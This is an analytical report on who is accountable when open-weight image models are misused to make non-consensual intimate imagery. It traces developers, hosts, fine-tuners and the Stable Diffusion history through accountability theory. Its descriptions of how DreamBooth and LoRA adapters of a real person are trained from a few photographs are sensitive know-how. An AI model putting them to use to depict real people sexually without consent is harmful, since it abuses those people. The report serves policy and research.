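# Who is accountable when an open-weight image model is misused: tracing the supply chain through developers, hosts and fine-tuners

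## How an open-weight image model is released, altered and passed on

An image model is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Others publish the model as a file that anyone can download, run on a home computer and change. A model published this way is called open-weight because the file contains its weights, the numbers set during training. Illustrators, advertisers and animators use these models, but other people use them to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Researchers and regulators call such images non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII.

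Several parties can play a part in making such an image, as an invented but ordinary case shows. A company trains a model and posts the weights on a public website. A hobbyist in another country downloads them, collects twenty photographs of one woman from her social media account, and trains an adapter, a small add-on file that makes the model draw her face. The hobbyist uploads the adapter to a model-hosting platform. Some weeks later, another stranger downloads both files and uses them at home to make pictures of her. The company has never heard of her. The platform holds a file with her name on it but never sees the pictures, and the hobbyist doesn't know who made them. If the woman finds out at all, she probably has only a picture to start from, with nothing in it that identifies the company, the hobbyist or the platform.

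### What the file contains

Most widely used open-weight image models are diffusion models, as Faisal notes in *Nvidia Releases Its First Image-Generating AI Model* (2026). To train one, engineers add random noise to a captioned picture and run a neural network that estimates the noise. They then adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖², where ε is the added noise and ε̂ is the estimate, and repeat this across an enormous collection of captioned pictures. The trained network can then generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step, with the user's text guiding every step.

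Removing noise pixel by pixel takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that training alone took 150 to 1,000 days of graphics-card time for the most powerful earlier diffusion models. The method it introduced compresses the picture first, then removes noise from the compressed version. At a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, so the network has one sixty-fourth as many positions to clean up. This reduction helped make it possible to generate images on a home computer.

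The weights hold everything the model learned in training. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), an announcement from the German company Black Forest Labs, describes a model whose image-generating part has 5.6 billion weights, which take up 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. A more compact version runs on a home graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, and a mid-range card produces a picture in under nine seconds.

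### Open weights and access through a company's website

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes closed from open models by how users access them. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's website or its API, which lets other companies' software connect to the model. Users can run and modify an open model without the developer's oversight.

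The two releases that started the current era differed in who controlled the model. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers when it released it in April 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that this allowed OpenAI to block explicit requests and the names of celebrities, check finished pictures, suspend accounts, and keep changing the system as problems came up. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion that August, and any checks included in the download ran on machines that users controlled. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of individuals at scale, while altered versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for it. The claim about DALL-E 2 is the weaker of the two, because only OpenAI held the full record of what people asked it for.

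Open weights do not always come with an open licence. Nvidia lets people download its first image model for non-commercial research only, and Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, publishes the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo under a research licence. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms effectively unenforceable once the weights are released. This is surely true for an anonymous person at home, but less obviously so for a registered company that sells a service built on the model, since a licensor can at least find and sue that company.

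A firm may release one model for download and restrict access to another's weights. Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein as a download in October 2026. Seven weeks later, the company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) presented a newer model that the public can use through a website and an API. Companies can license its weights.

### How people alter a model

A developer usually releases a general model, called the base model, and expects others to specialise it. Fine-tuning is further training of the base model on a smaller set of examples. Someone who wants better pictures of cattle, for example, can fine-tune it on pictures of cattle. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change, so the result is a second file as large as the first.

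Fine-tuning on one particular animal or person is harder, because training on a handful of pictures can easily ruin a large model. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) described a way to do it with three to five pictures. They captioned each picture with a rare word followed by an ordinary noun, such as "a [rare word] dog", and trained all the layers of the model until the rare word stood for that dog. This training alone tends to make the model produce the same dog even when the prompt just says "dog". To prevent this, they first had the original model generate about a thousand pictures of dogs in general, then trained on those at the same time as the pictures of the particular dog.

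The whole process took about five minutes for Stable Diffusion on one data-centre graphics card. Training the base model had taken 150,000 hours of graphics-card time, according to *Situating the social issues of image generation models* (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2023), which takes the figure from the documentation of Stable Diffusion v1.1. If the cards are comparable, training the base model took about 1.8 million times as long on a single card.

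Ruiz and colleagues tested DreamBooth on thirty subjects, of which twenty-one were objects and nine were live subjects or pets. The method also works on human faces. Kamachee and colleagues report that early misuse of Stable Diffusion had mostly targeted celebrities, whom a model can already depict because their images are in its training data. DreamBooth and some related editing techniques made it possible to target someone using school portraits or family snapshots, so nearly anyone could become a victim.

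DreamBooth still leaves its user with a full-size model for each subject. The method that removed this inconvenience came from work on language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to them. A model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For one such table W, the corrected table is

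W' = W + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin tables. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so it can be added to W cell by cell. The trainer picks r, the rank, and keeps it small. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged base model.

A 768 by 768 table holds 589,824 numbers. At rank 8, B and A each need 768 × 8 = 6,144 numbers, for a total of 12,288, or about 2% of the original. The correction is added unscaled when α = 8 and doubled when α = 16. Using fewer numbers narrows the range of possible changes, because every row of BA is a mixture of the same eight rows of A. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model rarely needs more than this, and on their language tests LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or slightly better.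 For image models, the best evidence is how often people choose LoRA. When Hawkins and colleagues examined models on Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, four in five of those that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" also carried the LoRA tag.

An adapter takes very few resources to make. Hawkins and colleagues cite as few as 20 pictures, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. They took these numbers from uploaders' descriptions and online tutorials rather than training anything themselves, so the numbers are closer to promotional claims than to measurements, but they fit well with what Ruiz and colleagues measured.

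Adapters are also small enough to share easily. In the most extreme example Hu and colleagues give, the file for an altered version of the language model GPT-3 shrinks from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, not counting the base model. A hundred altered versions then take up about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, while a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes. A platform can therefore offer thousands of adapters using little storage and leave each visitor to download the base model once.

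An adapter is a list of changes to a base model, so it works only with that model or a close relative. This matters for responsibility because both files contribute to the image. In the case of the woman above, the adapter supplies her face and the base model supplies nearly everything else, including whatever it can generate of a naked body. The company could truthfully say that its file contains nothing about her, and the hobbyist could truthfully say that the adapter cannot produce a picture on its own.

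As Hu and colleagues explain, anyone who holds both files can add BA to W and save the result as an ordinary full-size model. The merged file works by itself, and someone who has only that file cannot tell from the numbers which part of them came from the base model and which from the adapter.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Downloaded copies of a model keep working as before even if the developer deletes its page, changes the licence or releases a safer version. People can also put their copies back online. Kamachee and colleagues drew some of their data from a website that exists to archive Civitai's models and so evade its moderation.

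Hugging Face (2026), the largest general platform for sharing AI models, reported in its spring survey that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If a developer finds a fault after three months and withdraws the model, most interested people will probably already have the file. Withdrawal can still do some good because newcomers have to search harder, and Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles reduce harm even where they cannot prevent it. But withdrawal does not recall copies that people have already downloaded, so only the decision before release covers every copy.

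### The models in use in late 2026

Several base models were available in the autumn of 2026. Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1, which has 7 billion weights, in September (TechNode, *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing*, 2026). Martindale's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (2026) reported that it could generate a picture in under 30 seconds on a home graphics card from 2020. Black Forest Labs compares FLUX 3 Image Klein with Qwen-Image-2.1 and with Krea 2, which has 12.9 billion weights. *Z-Image* describes its model as a backbone for other people's work. The Chinese company MiniMax released H3-Image in November (TechNode, *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images*, 2026).

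Nvidia's model, Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, followed on 25 November. Unlike the diffusion models described above, it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. It is free to download but may be impractical to run at home. The reference set-up uses four data-centre graphics cards, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026), a Chinese news report.

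People keep downloading old models after new ones are released. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues did their study. In spring 2026, techfordev, a site that copies Hugging Face's listings, still showed 1.5 million for it and 2 million for its successor, Stable Diffusion XL.

### Who is in the chain

Nine roles recur in the chains that lead to misuse, though a chain may not include them all. For example, the hobbyist's adapter above involved no payment.

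| Role | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier, who gathers pictures and captions | The collection, if anyone checks it | Can filter the collection or withdraw it, but cannot reach existing copies |
| Compute supplier, who sells or rents graphics cards | Who the customer is and how much they use | Can refuse a customer before training |
| Developer, who trains the base model | The training data and the results of its own tests | Can choose the data and withhold the weights; has no hold on copies after release |
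| Host, who stores models for download | Files, descriptions, accounts and download counts | Can refuse or delete a file and ban an uploader |
| Fine-tuner, who alters the model | The training pictures, and so the person in them | Can decline to train or share the altered version |
| Service operator, who runs a model for visitors | Every request and every picture | Can block requests or close the service |
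| Payment firm | The seller and the sums | Can cut off a seller's income, but not free downloads |
| Investor | What the company reports to its backers | Can set conditions before paying |
| User | The request and the finished picture | Can refrain from making or sharing it |

One company may fill several of these roles. Nvidia made the hardware on which Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 Image Klein, helped to prepare the compact builds, publishes recipes for fine-tuning the model, and now develops its own image model. Investors also have a financial stake in how widely people adopt Black Forest Labs' models. The company has raised more than $450 million, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026).

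Kamachee and colleagues identify developers and hosts as the bottlenecks because there are few of them and nearly everything passes through them. According to the table, this holds for developers only until the day of release. Hosts have trouble knowing where to look. On Hugging Face, the 200 most popular models of all kinds account for about half of all downloads, so a small staff could review those carefully. But about half of the platform's 2 million models have fewer than 200 downloads each, and an adapter made to depict a private person is far more likely to be among them.

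Knowledge and control are held by different parties all along the chain. The developer, who had the most say over what the model can draw, knows nothing about the woman in the photographs, while the hobbyist who knew exactly who she was had no part in building the model. When a single firm designs, makes and sells a product, it is the obvious party to hold accountable, meaning to call before a body that can judge its conduct and impose consequences. Can researchers show who should answer for an open-weight model's misuse by tracing the organisations, money and files around it, even though nobody in the chain made the whole of it?

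## Ecosystem mapping and what it assumes about responsibility

Ecosystem mapping means tracing the organisations, money, data, values and distribution channels around a technology. Researchers who map an image model ask who paid for its training, where the training pictures came from, why the developer chose its licence, and which websites host the files. A map linking a picture's likely sources to named companies would help the woman whose face was used to train an adapter, but she still wouldn't know which of those companies owes her an explanation.

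### Where the method comes from

The method draws on two academic fields. Infrastructure studies examines systems such as railways and power grids, which many organisations build up over decades and most people notice only when they fail. Platform studies examines products such as game consoles and social networks, where one company owns a programmable core and outsiders build on it under that company's rules. *Infrastructure studies meet platform studies in the age of Google and Facebook* (Plantin, Lagoze and colleagues, 2018) argued that scholars needed both fields because platforms had become as widespread and hard to avoid as older infrastructure, and infrastructure was coming to look more like a set of platforms.

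Google and Facebook kept control of what they built. Facebook can change the terms on which other companies' software connects to it, or cut a company off, so a map of everything that depends on Facebook also shows roughly what Facebook could stop. A map of everything that depends on a downloadable model does not show what its developer could stop, because the developer cannot stop the people who build on it.

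In *Unmaking AI Imagemaking*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) apply this kind of analysis to image models, using Stable Diffusion as their test case. They propose three lines of inquiry. "Unmaking the data" means examining where the training pictures came from, who selected them and what the selection left out. "Unmaking the output" means prompting the model repeatedly and studying the results. When they asked two versions of Stable Diffusion for lawyers and nurses, the lawyers looked male and the nurses looked female. "Unmaking the ecosystem" means examining the values, structures and incentives around the model's production. It covers corporate structures, investment, hardware, development teams, online communities, and decisions about licences, access and moderation.

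They offer these as perspectives rather than fixed procedures, and concede that ecosystems have no "ready-made boundaries". A researcher therefore has to decide where to stop. One who maps only the company will find different responsible parties from one who also maps the fan forums.

Munn and colleagues looked at the forums and found that Stable Diffusion came from a partnership rather than a single firm, under a licence that let people adapt it freely. A large community had grown up around it, including a Reddit group with 170,000 subscribers, and had produced more variants of the model than anyone could survey. Stability AI deliberately encouraged this community. They conclude that openness "defers considerable responsibility for image production". Stability AI could distance itself from what people did with Stable Diffusion because the model seemed to belong to the internet at large.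 The makers of DALL-E and Midjourney could not do the same because the public closely associates those models with their parent companies.

Munn and colleagues describe how responsibility gets passed along, but they don't say who should bear it, and they write that they mean neither to champion nor to condemn. Saying that Stability AI deferred responsibility implies that it had some to defer, but they don't establish how much, for what, or to whom. *Unmaking AI*, the revised journal version by Munn, Magee and colleagues (2025), still describes the ecosystem step as a study of values, structures and incentives.

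The evidence is also thinner than the confident prose suggests, since it consists largely of public material such as the founder's remarks, release notes and press reports. The 2023 paper credits the partnership with full transparency about code, production process and datasets, but elsewhere objects that much of the pipeline, from investment and hardware to training and deployment, remains confidential. These claims can both be true if the makers published their code and kept their contracts private. But the contracts would be the place to check whether an investor or a supplier of computing power could have set conditions on the release.

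### Maps drawn as graphs

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) presents a database of assets (datasets, models and applications). Each entry lists the asset's dependencies, which are the other assets needed to build it. Drawing an arrow for every dependency produces a directed graph.

On 16 March 2023 the graph held 262 assets: 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications. They came from 63 organisations and were linked by 356 dependencies. The team had also recorded 3,850 pieces of descriptive information, about fifteen per asset. On the card for the language model GPT-3, for example, some fields identify the asset, such as its name, organisation and date. Others describe how OpenAI made it, including size, dependencies, hardware, training time, emissions and quality control. The rest concern its use: access, licence, intended and prohibited uses, monitoring and a channel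 for feedback.

The fields about use come closest to addressing accountability. The GPT-3 card's monitoring field records that OpenAI reviews all uses of the model. A developer could not truthfully enter that for an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

In the woman's case, the map would list the adapter as an asset with two dependencies, the base model and the twenty photographs, and with the hobbyist in the organisation field. It would have no entry for the finished picture or the person who made it, because neither is a dataset, a model or an application. An adapter for drawing cattle would have the same arrow from the same base model. The arrow shows only that building the adapter required the base model, so readers cannot use it to tell a harmful use from a harmless one.

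Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged the gaps in their mapping, using the term "dark matter" for assets that must exist but about which the public knows almost nothing, such as GPT-4's training data. For open-weight image models, much of the dark matter is downstream, in private adapters and the pictures people make with them.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger successor to that database and shares two of its researchers. It maps organisations rather than files. The team's software searches Google month by month for public documents about 36 large model providers, including Stability AI, Hugging Face and Nvidia. A language model then extracts every relationship it finds and labels it by type, such as investment, provision, ownership or regulation. More than 13,000 documents, dated from November 2022 to October 2026, yielded about 9,700 organisations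 and other actors. The team checked 50 relationships by hand and found 45 correct on all five points checked. One had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four, in some cases because the source page had gone.

The extraction looks reliable, but its coverage is a problem for anyone studying misuse. The searches use terms such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". For their analysis, Cen and colleagues drop individual people and any actor who appears in fewer than three rows of the data, which leaves 4,520 actors. A hobbyist who uploads adapters under a pseudonym issues no press releases, and would be excluded as an individual even if a journalist wrote about them. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the map is densest around the large model providers, which were already the easiest parties to find. They call mapping a necessary step towards accountability, which seems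 right but leaves open what the other steps are.

### What a finding of accountability needs

In 2007 Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, gave the most widely used definition of accountability, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a regulator or a parliamentary committee. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* ("Who is to blame when algorithms err?", 2022) divides this definition into five parts: the actor, the forum, their relationship, the content and scope of the account, and the possible consequences.

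*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) follows Bovens in separating this arrangement from accountability as a virtue, the quality of being transparent and responsive. Open-weight developers can do well on the virtue because they publish papers, model descriptions and sometimes code for anyone to read. But a company that publishes all this may still not owe an answer to any particular person. The woman can read the base model's documentation, but nobody has to reply to her.

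When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, described this in 1980 as "the problem of many hands". Thompson rejected both blaming whoever stood at the top and blaming the group as a whole. In Thompson's view, a person is responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) returned to Nissenbaum's work to examine who is accountable, for what, to whom and in which circumstances.

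These definitions imply that a finding of accountability needs four things beyond a link on a map.

| What the finding needs | What a map can supply | What someone still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| A contribution to the harm | That one party's file or money went into another's work | Whether it made the harm easier or more likely |
| Power to prevent the harm | Who runs a site, holds an account or signed a contract | What that party could have done at the time, and at what cost |
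| Knowledge of the harm, or good reason to foresee it | Dated public warnings, if the map includes them | What the party actually knew, or should have found out |
| A body able to demand an answer | Courts and regulators, if the map includes them | Whether their authority reaches this party |

This report assembles the test from earlier work, none of which proposes it in this form. Contribution, power and knowledge come from Thompson's conditions for blame, and the body that can demand an answer comes from Bovens.

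Legal scholars have arrived at a similar list. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) would allocate responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity for prevention. Because it covers banks, platforms and other firms that already have a regulator, it does not need to ask whether a forum exists. It can also leave the main responsibility with the regulated firm that uses the AI and assign some to the parties further up the chain. The person who made the pictures of the woman is unregulated and anonymous, so in that case there is no regulated firm to hold mainly responsible.

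Reed and colleagues also report a stricter view from Fraser and Suzor's *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025), which holds that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has knowledge and control at the same time. This condition is hard to meet for open weights, because a developer's control ends at release and most of the detailed knowledge of misuse arrives later. On this view, a developer can answer only for its later releases and for what it could have foreseen when it published the weights.

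What the developer could have foreseen depends on how one describes the harm. A claimant's lawyer would say the developer should have foreseen sexual images of real people, while the developer's lawyer would say nobody could have foreseen this picture of this woman, made with an adapter that did not exist yet. I think most readers would side with the claimant, because the developer was deciding whether to release the model to everyone, and one can foresee that such a release will increase the number of these pictures without being able to identify the victims.

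The hobbyist presents the opposite difficulty. The hobbyist contributed to the harm by training the adapter, could have declined to do so, and knew whose face it was. But the woman may have no court that can reach a pseudonymous account in another country. The host is easier to reach because it is a registered company. It distributed the adapter and could have deleted it, so the argument would be about knowledge, specifically whether a woman's name on a file is enough to put a company on notice or whether somebody has to complain first.

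### The single-producer assumption

Most thinking about accountability for technology starts from the simpler assumption that one organisation makes a product, controls it and can answer for it. A review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, finds this assumption in most proposed rules for algorithms. They presume that some regulated party, whether the creator, the vendor or whoever puts the system to use, can control its inputs, structure or outputs.

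Mapping can carry the same assumption without anyone stating it. Munn and colleagues explain how Stable Diffusion let its maker distance itself, and they contrast it with a corporate product, "where responsibility is clear". Cen and colleagues write that organisations near the start of a chain generally have significant influence, because their behaviour affects everyone further along. For a company that supplies a service, that influence may well amount to control. A developer of open weights has influence without control, but the arrow on a map is the same in both cases.

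Cobbe and colleagues give the fullest criticism of the assumption. They argue that companies now assemble software from services that other companies run, so what a product does depends on several parties working together. Their example is a home thermostat that uses data from a national weather service, which gets its readings from thermometers belonging to somebody else. The participants need not have planned the result or know one another. Each may understand little about parties only one or two steps away, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. They leave open that a single organisation may be the right one to hold to account, but conclude that finding it becomes much harder.

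Later work has applied the horizon to other systems and made it more exact. *Position is Power* (2025) applies it to system prompts, the standing instructions that companies add to a language model before a user types anything, and points out that each company in a chain can see only the instructions it added itself. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) treat the limit as a number, m. They assume that whoever holds a component knows the components it came from only up to m steps back, so any interaction further back is hidden from the holder. With m = 1, a company that fine-tunes a model knows which base model and pictures it used, but not whether some of those pictures were already in the base model's training data.

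That definition traces the chain back to suppliers. For misuse, it is more important to trace the chain forwards, and there open weights differ from most of the systems that Cobbe and colleagues discuss. They concentrate on services, where the provider processes and bills for every request and so could find out a good deal about what its customers do. When someone downloads a model, the exchange ends with the file transfer, and the developer learns little more than that a download took place.

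Still, how much of the supply chain a company can see depends partly on its own choices. A developer chooses whether to release weights or run a service, and a host chooses whether to search its own file names. Service providers usually make few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend, as Cobbe and colleagues note, even though the requests pass through the providers' own systems. It would be odd to excuse a company for failing to see something it could easily have checked but chose not to.

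Hopkins and colleagues also worry about control, since a company that depends on someone else's model may be unable to undo a change its supplier makes. With downloaded weights, the developer is the one who cannot undo other people's changes.

### Developers who see responsibility as someone else's

Mapping the supply chain is not enough to establish accountability if the people in it see misuse as someone else's job. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects about the questions developers are meant to consider under responsible AI guidelines. The engineers often thought these questions were outside their power, competence or responsibility. Because they built modules for others to combine, they tended to assume that the ethical work belonged to the person before or after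 them in the chain.

Widder and Nafus call this dislocated accountability. It is a different problem from the horizon, because an engineer might know exactly who will use a module and still believe that preventing harm is the user's job. Developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had already shown this attitude. They said they were committed to preventing harm but left the main responsibility to their users.

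As a remedy, Widder and Nafus borrow the idea of located accountability from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. Guidelines are usually written for a developer who can see and control the whole system, but hardly anyone can. It would be more realistic to ask people to answer for the relationships they have. A host has a relationship with its uploaders, and a fine-tuner has one with the person in the training pictures, even if that person never agreed to it.

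In the study closest to this subject, *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed contributors to an open-source deepfake software project. Three beliefs shaped how the contributors saw their responsibilities. They valued the freedom to use software for any purpose, the free-software movement's first principle. They regarded technology as neutral. They also thought that deepfakes were coming whether or not they worked on them.

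The study places harms on a continuum, from those that come from how developers build a system to those that come from how people use it. Open code helps address harms from development, because outsiders can inspect it and report faults. It does little about harmful use, and it also gives the tool to people who want to abuse it. Ethics programmes designed for companies don't transfer well to open-source projects, since they rely on an employer who can withhold the product.

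This is one project, and interviews record what people believe about their responsibilities, not how far they are right. Two of the beliefs are claims about facts. People who call a tool neutral are denying that they contributed to the harm, and people who call deepfakes inevitable are denying that they could have prevented it. The second claim is doubtful if, as Kamachee and colleagues argue, even modest obstacles reduce misuse. Someone else might well have written the software eventually, but a year's delay or a version that is harder to use would still have spared some people. The appeal to freedom is different, and a map of the ecosystem can't settle it, because a person can admit that they contributed to a harm and could have prevented it, and still hold that users' freedom comes first.

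### The objection to tracing harm through a stack

Critics of ecosystem mapping can go further and doubt that harm can be traced down a chain at all. *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (Offert and Dhaliwal, 2025) makes this case against fellow critics of AI in the humanities. It argues that these critics imagine a system as a stack of layers that computes an output from an input. When the output is offensive, they trace it back to a faulty layer and draw conclusions about the whole system. Offert and Dhaliwal call this the "stack casuistry", where casuistry means habitually settling a difficult case with a generalisation that doesn't fit it.

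Offert and Dhaliwal's main reason is that generative models work with probabilities. The same prompt can produce a different picture a second later, so one picture is weak evidence about the system that made it. Products also change constantly, and two users may be using different versions without knowing it. Offert and Dhaliwal question whether a few striking examples can establish that the harms are structural, though they do not deny that they are. The grids of lawyers and nurses in *Unmaking AI Imagemaking* are open to this criticism, although Munn and colleagues cite much larger studies that found similar patterns and say they did not set out to prove bias.

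Applied to misuse, the objection would be that tracing one abusive picture back through the adapter and base model to the dataset treats the chain as a stack in which each layer determined the next, even though the picture came from a random starting point and might have turned out differently.

Accountability concerns what people did, and their decisions were not random. Investigators can establish when a company released the weights and which tests it had run beforehand, or how long a host left a file up after receiving a complaint. They can do this without deciding which layer produced which part of a picture.

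Researchers can also make causal claims about probabilistic effects if they compare many cases instead of interpreting one. Hopkins and colleagues tested whether choices made in a base model still matter after someone else has fine-tuned it. They varied whether the base model met certain standards of fairness, and found that this changed the trade-off between performance and fairness in the models built on it, even when the later developer used a different standard. The experiment shows that a developer's choices can measurably affect models that other people make, but it did not concern sexual imagery, so it cannot show that any particular choice leads to abuse.

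The misuse of image models also differs from the failures Offert and Dhaliwal discuss, such as hands with too many fingers, which nobody asked for and which newer models have largely stopped producing. The man who makes pictures of the woman gets what he wants, using an adapter trained to make the model draw her every time. Randomness changes her pose or the lighting but hardly affects whether the picture shows her.

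The objection is partly right, because nobody can say that the base model was responsible for 60% of a finished picture. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup, which no one can separate again, and an adapter merged into its base model is a good example. Anyone making a finding against a developer will therefore usually have to say that its decision raised the risk of such pictures, and will rarely be able to say which pictures would not exist without that decision.

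Offert and Dhaliwal suggest thinking of pipelines, which carry material between changing systems, rather than stacks. *The Market in the Model* (Salvaggio, 2026) takes a similar approach, tracing the latent diffusion model component by component. Even the simplest such model contains at least three neural networks, and engineers had built many of the parts for other purposes. The web archive behind the training pictures, for instance, began as a way to help start-ups compete with Google's search engine. This account explains the look of the pictures better than a simple stack would. It also makes accountability harder to assign, since people who archived web pages for search engines had little reason to foresee fake nudes. But a pipeline still has owners at various points, and someone has to ask what each of them could have known.

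### Answering for what, and to whom

Supply-chain theorists have recently begun to ask what the injured person needs, as well as who is to blame. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes how each company in a chain can plausibly blame another, until the harm seems to be nobody's fault. It distinguishes four responses: recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening.

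The woman would have to turn to different parties for different remedies. The host can stop further downloads of the adapter by deleting it. Nobody can repair the harm, because that would require deleting every copy of the adapter and the pictures. The hobbyist or the man who made the pictures may owe her compensation, but she can collect it only if someone can identify them and they have money. Only the developer could have acted before there was a model to adapt. Asking who is accountable in general hides these differences and lets each party defend itself by pointing to a remedy it cannot provide.

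Hopkins and colleagues also consider how much power each party has to obtain a response. Their worked example is a chain of companies supplying AI for health care, which can at least appeal to their contracts. The woman has no contract to appeal to, because she did not buy the model, open an account with the host or agree to the licence. Any right to an answer has to come from the law or from the host's willingness to listen to people who are not its customers.

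The more pessimistic *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that accountability for AI is impossible under nine categories of conditions, including responsibility spread across organisations and causes that no one can trace. This is too strong for supply chains, where some gaps exist only because no one kept records. A host can require uploaders to name the base model an adapter needs and can keep their contact details, and a developer can keep its pre-release test results.

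Several actors can also be held accountable at once. *Computer Says No* (2021) takes up the idea of a "networked account" from a review by Maranke Wieringa, in which several actors each have to explain and justify their own part. A forum could then ask the developer about its tests and the host about its complaints, without first deciding which of them made the image possible. *What's my role?* (2024) reports a related proposal by Thompson to give oversight to additional bodies and assign conflicting responsibilities to different ones. Somebody inside a government has the authority to set up such bodies, but nobody has that authority over a whole supply chain that runs from a company in Germany, through an American website, to a user in a third country. Each state can therefore question only the parties within its reach.

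## Stable Diffusion, 2022: a model with several makers

Stable Diffusion is a good test case for ecosystem mapping because a 2025 copyright trial in London left an unusually full record of how it came about, including emails and chat messages from the weeks before its release in August 2022. A university research group, two companies and a non-profit that collected links to pictures all played a large part in the first versions. Despite the trial record, published accounts differ on whose model it was.

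### Who designed it, trained it and paid for it

Stable Diffusion's design came from academic research. Björn Ommer and Robin Rombach belonged to CompVis, a group that started at Heidelberg University and moved to Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Patrick Esser, who worked with them on the latent diffusion paper, was at Runway, a creative software company. The day after the paper came out in December 2021, CompVis published the code and weights of its own latent diffusion model. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith recounts this history in her judgment on the picture agency's claim in the High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Both sides agreed that Stability AI was not responsible for that early model. But Stability's expert testified that the paper and the published code had supplied the underlying architecture of Stable Diffusion.

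Stability, a British company then run by its founder Emad Mostaque, provided the computing power. Mostaque and Rombach agreed that Rombach and another CompVis researcher could use Stability's cluster of graphics cards, which was hosted by Amazon's cloud business. Bommasani and colleagues put the number of cards at 256. If that figure and the 150,000 hours of card time in the documentation of version 1.1 describe the same work, the training took about 24 days. Ommer said that the extra computing power and training examples had made the group's model one of the most powerful of its kind.

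The pictures were found through LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg, which had filtered a public web archive to make a list of 5.85 billion picture addresses with captions. The list contained no pictures, so the team training the model had to download them first, and Stability says the copies were stored on its Amazon cluster. Stability also admitted that it had let LAION use the cluster around the time LAION published the list. Stability's arrangement with Amazon therefore supported both the dataset and the model, which would put the company near the centre of a map of payments.

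On 22 August 2022 CompVis released four versions of Stable Diffusion, numbered 1.1 to 1.4, which were saved stages of the training. People downloaded the weights from CompVis's page on Hugging Face and the code from its page on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The same day, Stability announced the release on its website and recommended DreamStudio, a commercial service that ran version 1.4 on Stability's computers. Stability said that by mid-October DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users and people had downloaded the open version more than 200,000 times.

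Rombach, one of the main authors, moved that autumn from the university to Stability, the company that had paid for the computing, as head of research. In November, about three months after the first release, Stability released version 2.0. It had trained this model from scratch on a new selection of pictures, so the successor was clearly its own.

### Accounts that disagree

Bommasani and colleagues use Stable Diffusion as the worked example for their database of AI assets. In their account, the two universities and Runway trained the model on LAION's data, and Stability appears only as the maker of an image-editing product built on it. They list suppliers of computing power among the parties with a stake in such a model, but their example gives the number of graphics cards without naming the company that paid for them.

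Others give Stability the main role. Kamachee and colleagues, in their study of deepfake abuse, name it as the company that released the weights. Some reporters did the same at the time. In *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) credited Stability alone with introducing the image generator. Stability AI (2023) described its role more modestly, writing in a May 2023 statement to the US House of Representatives that it had "collaborated with research partners" to release the model.

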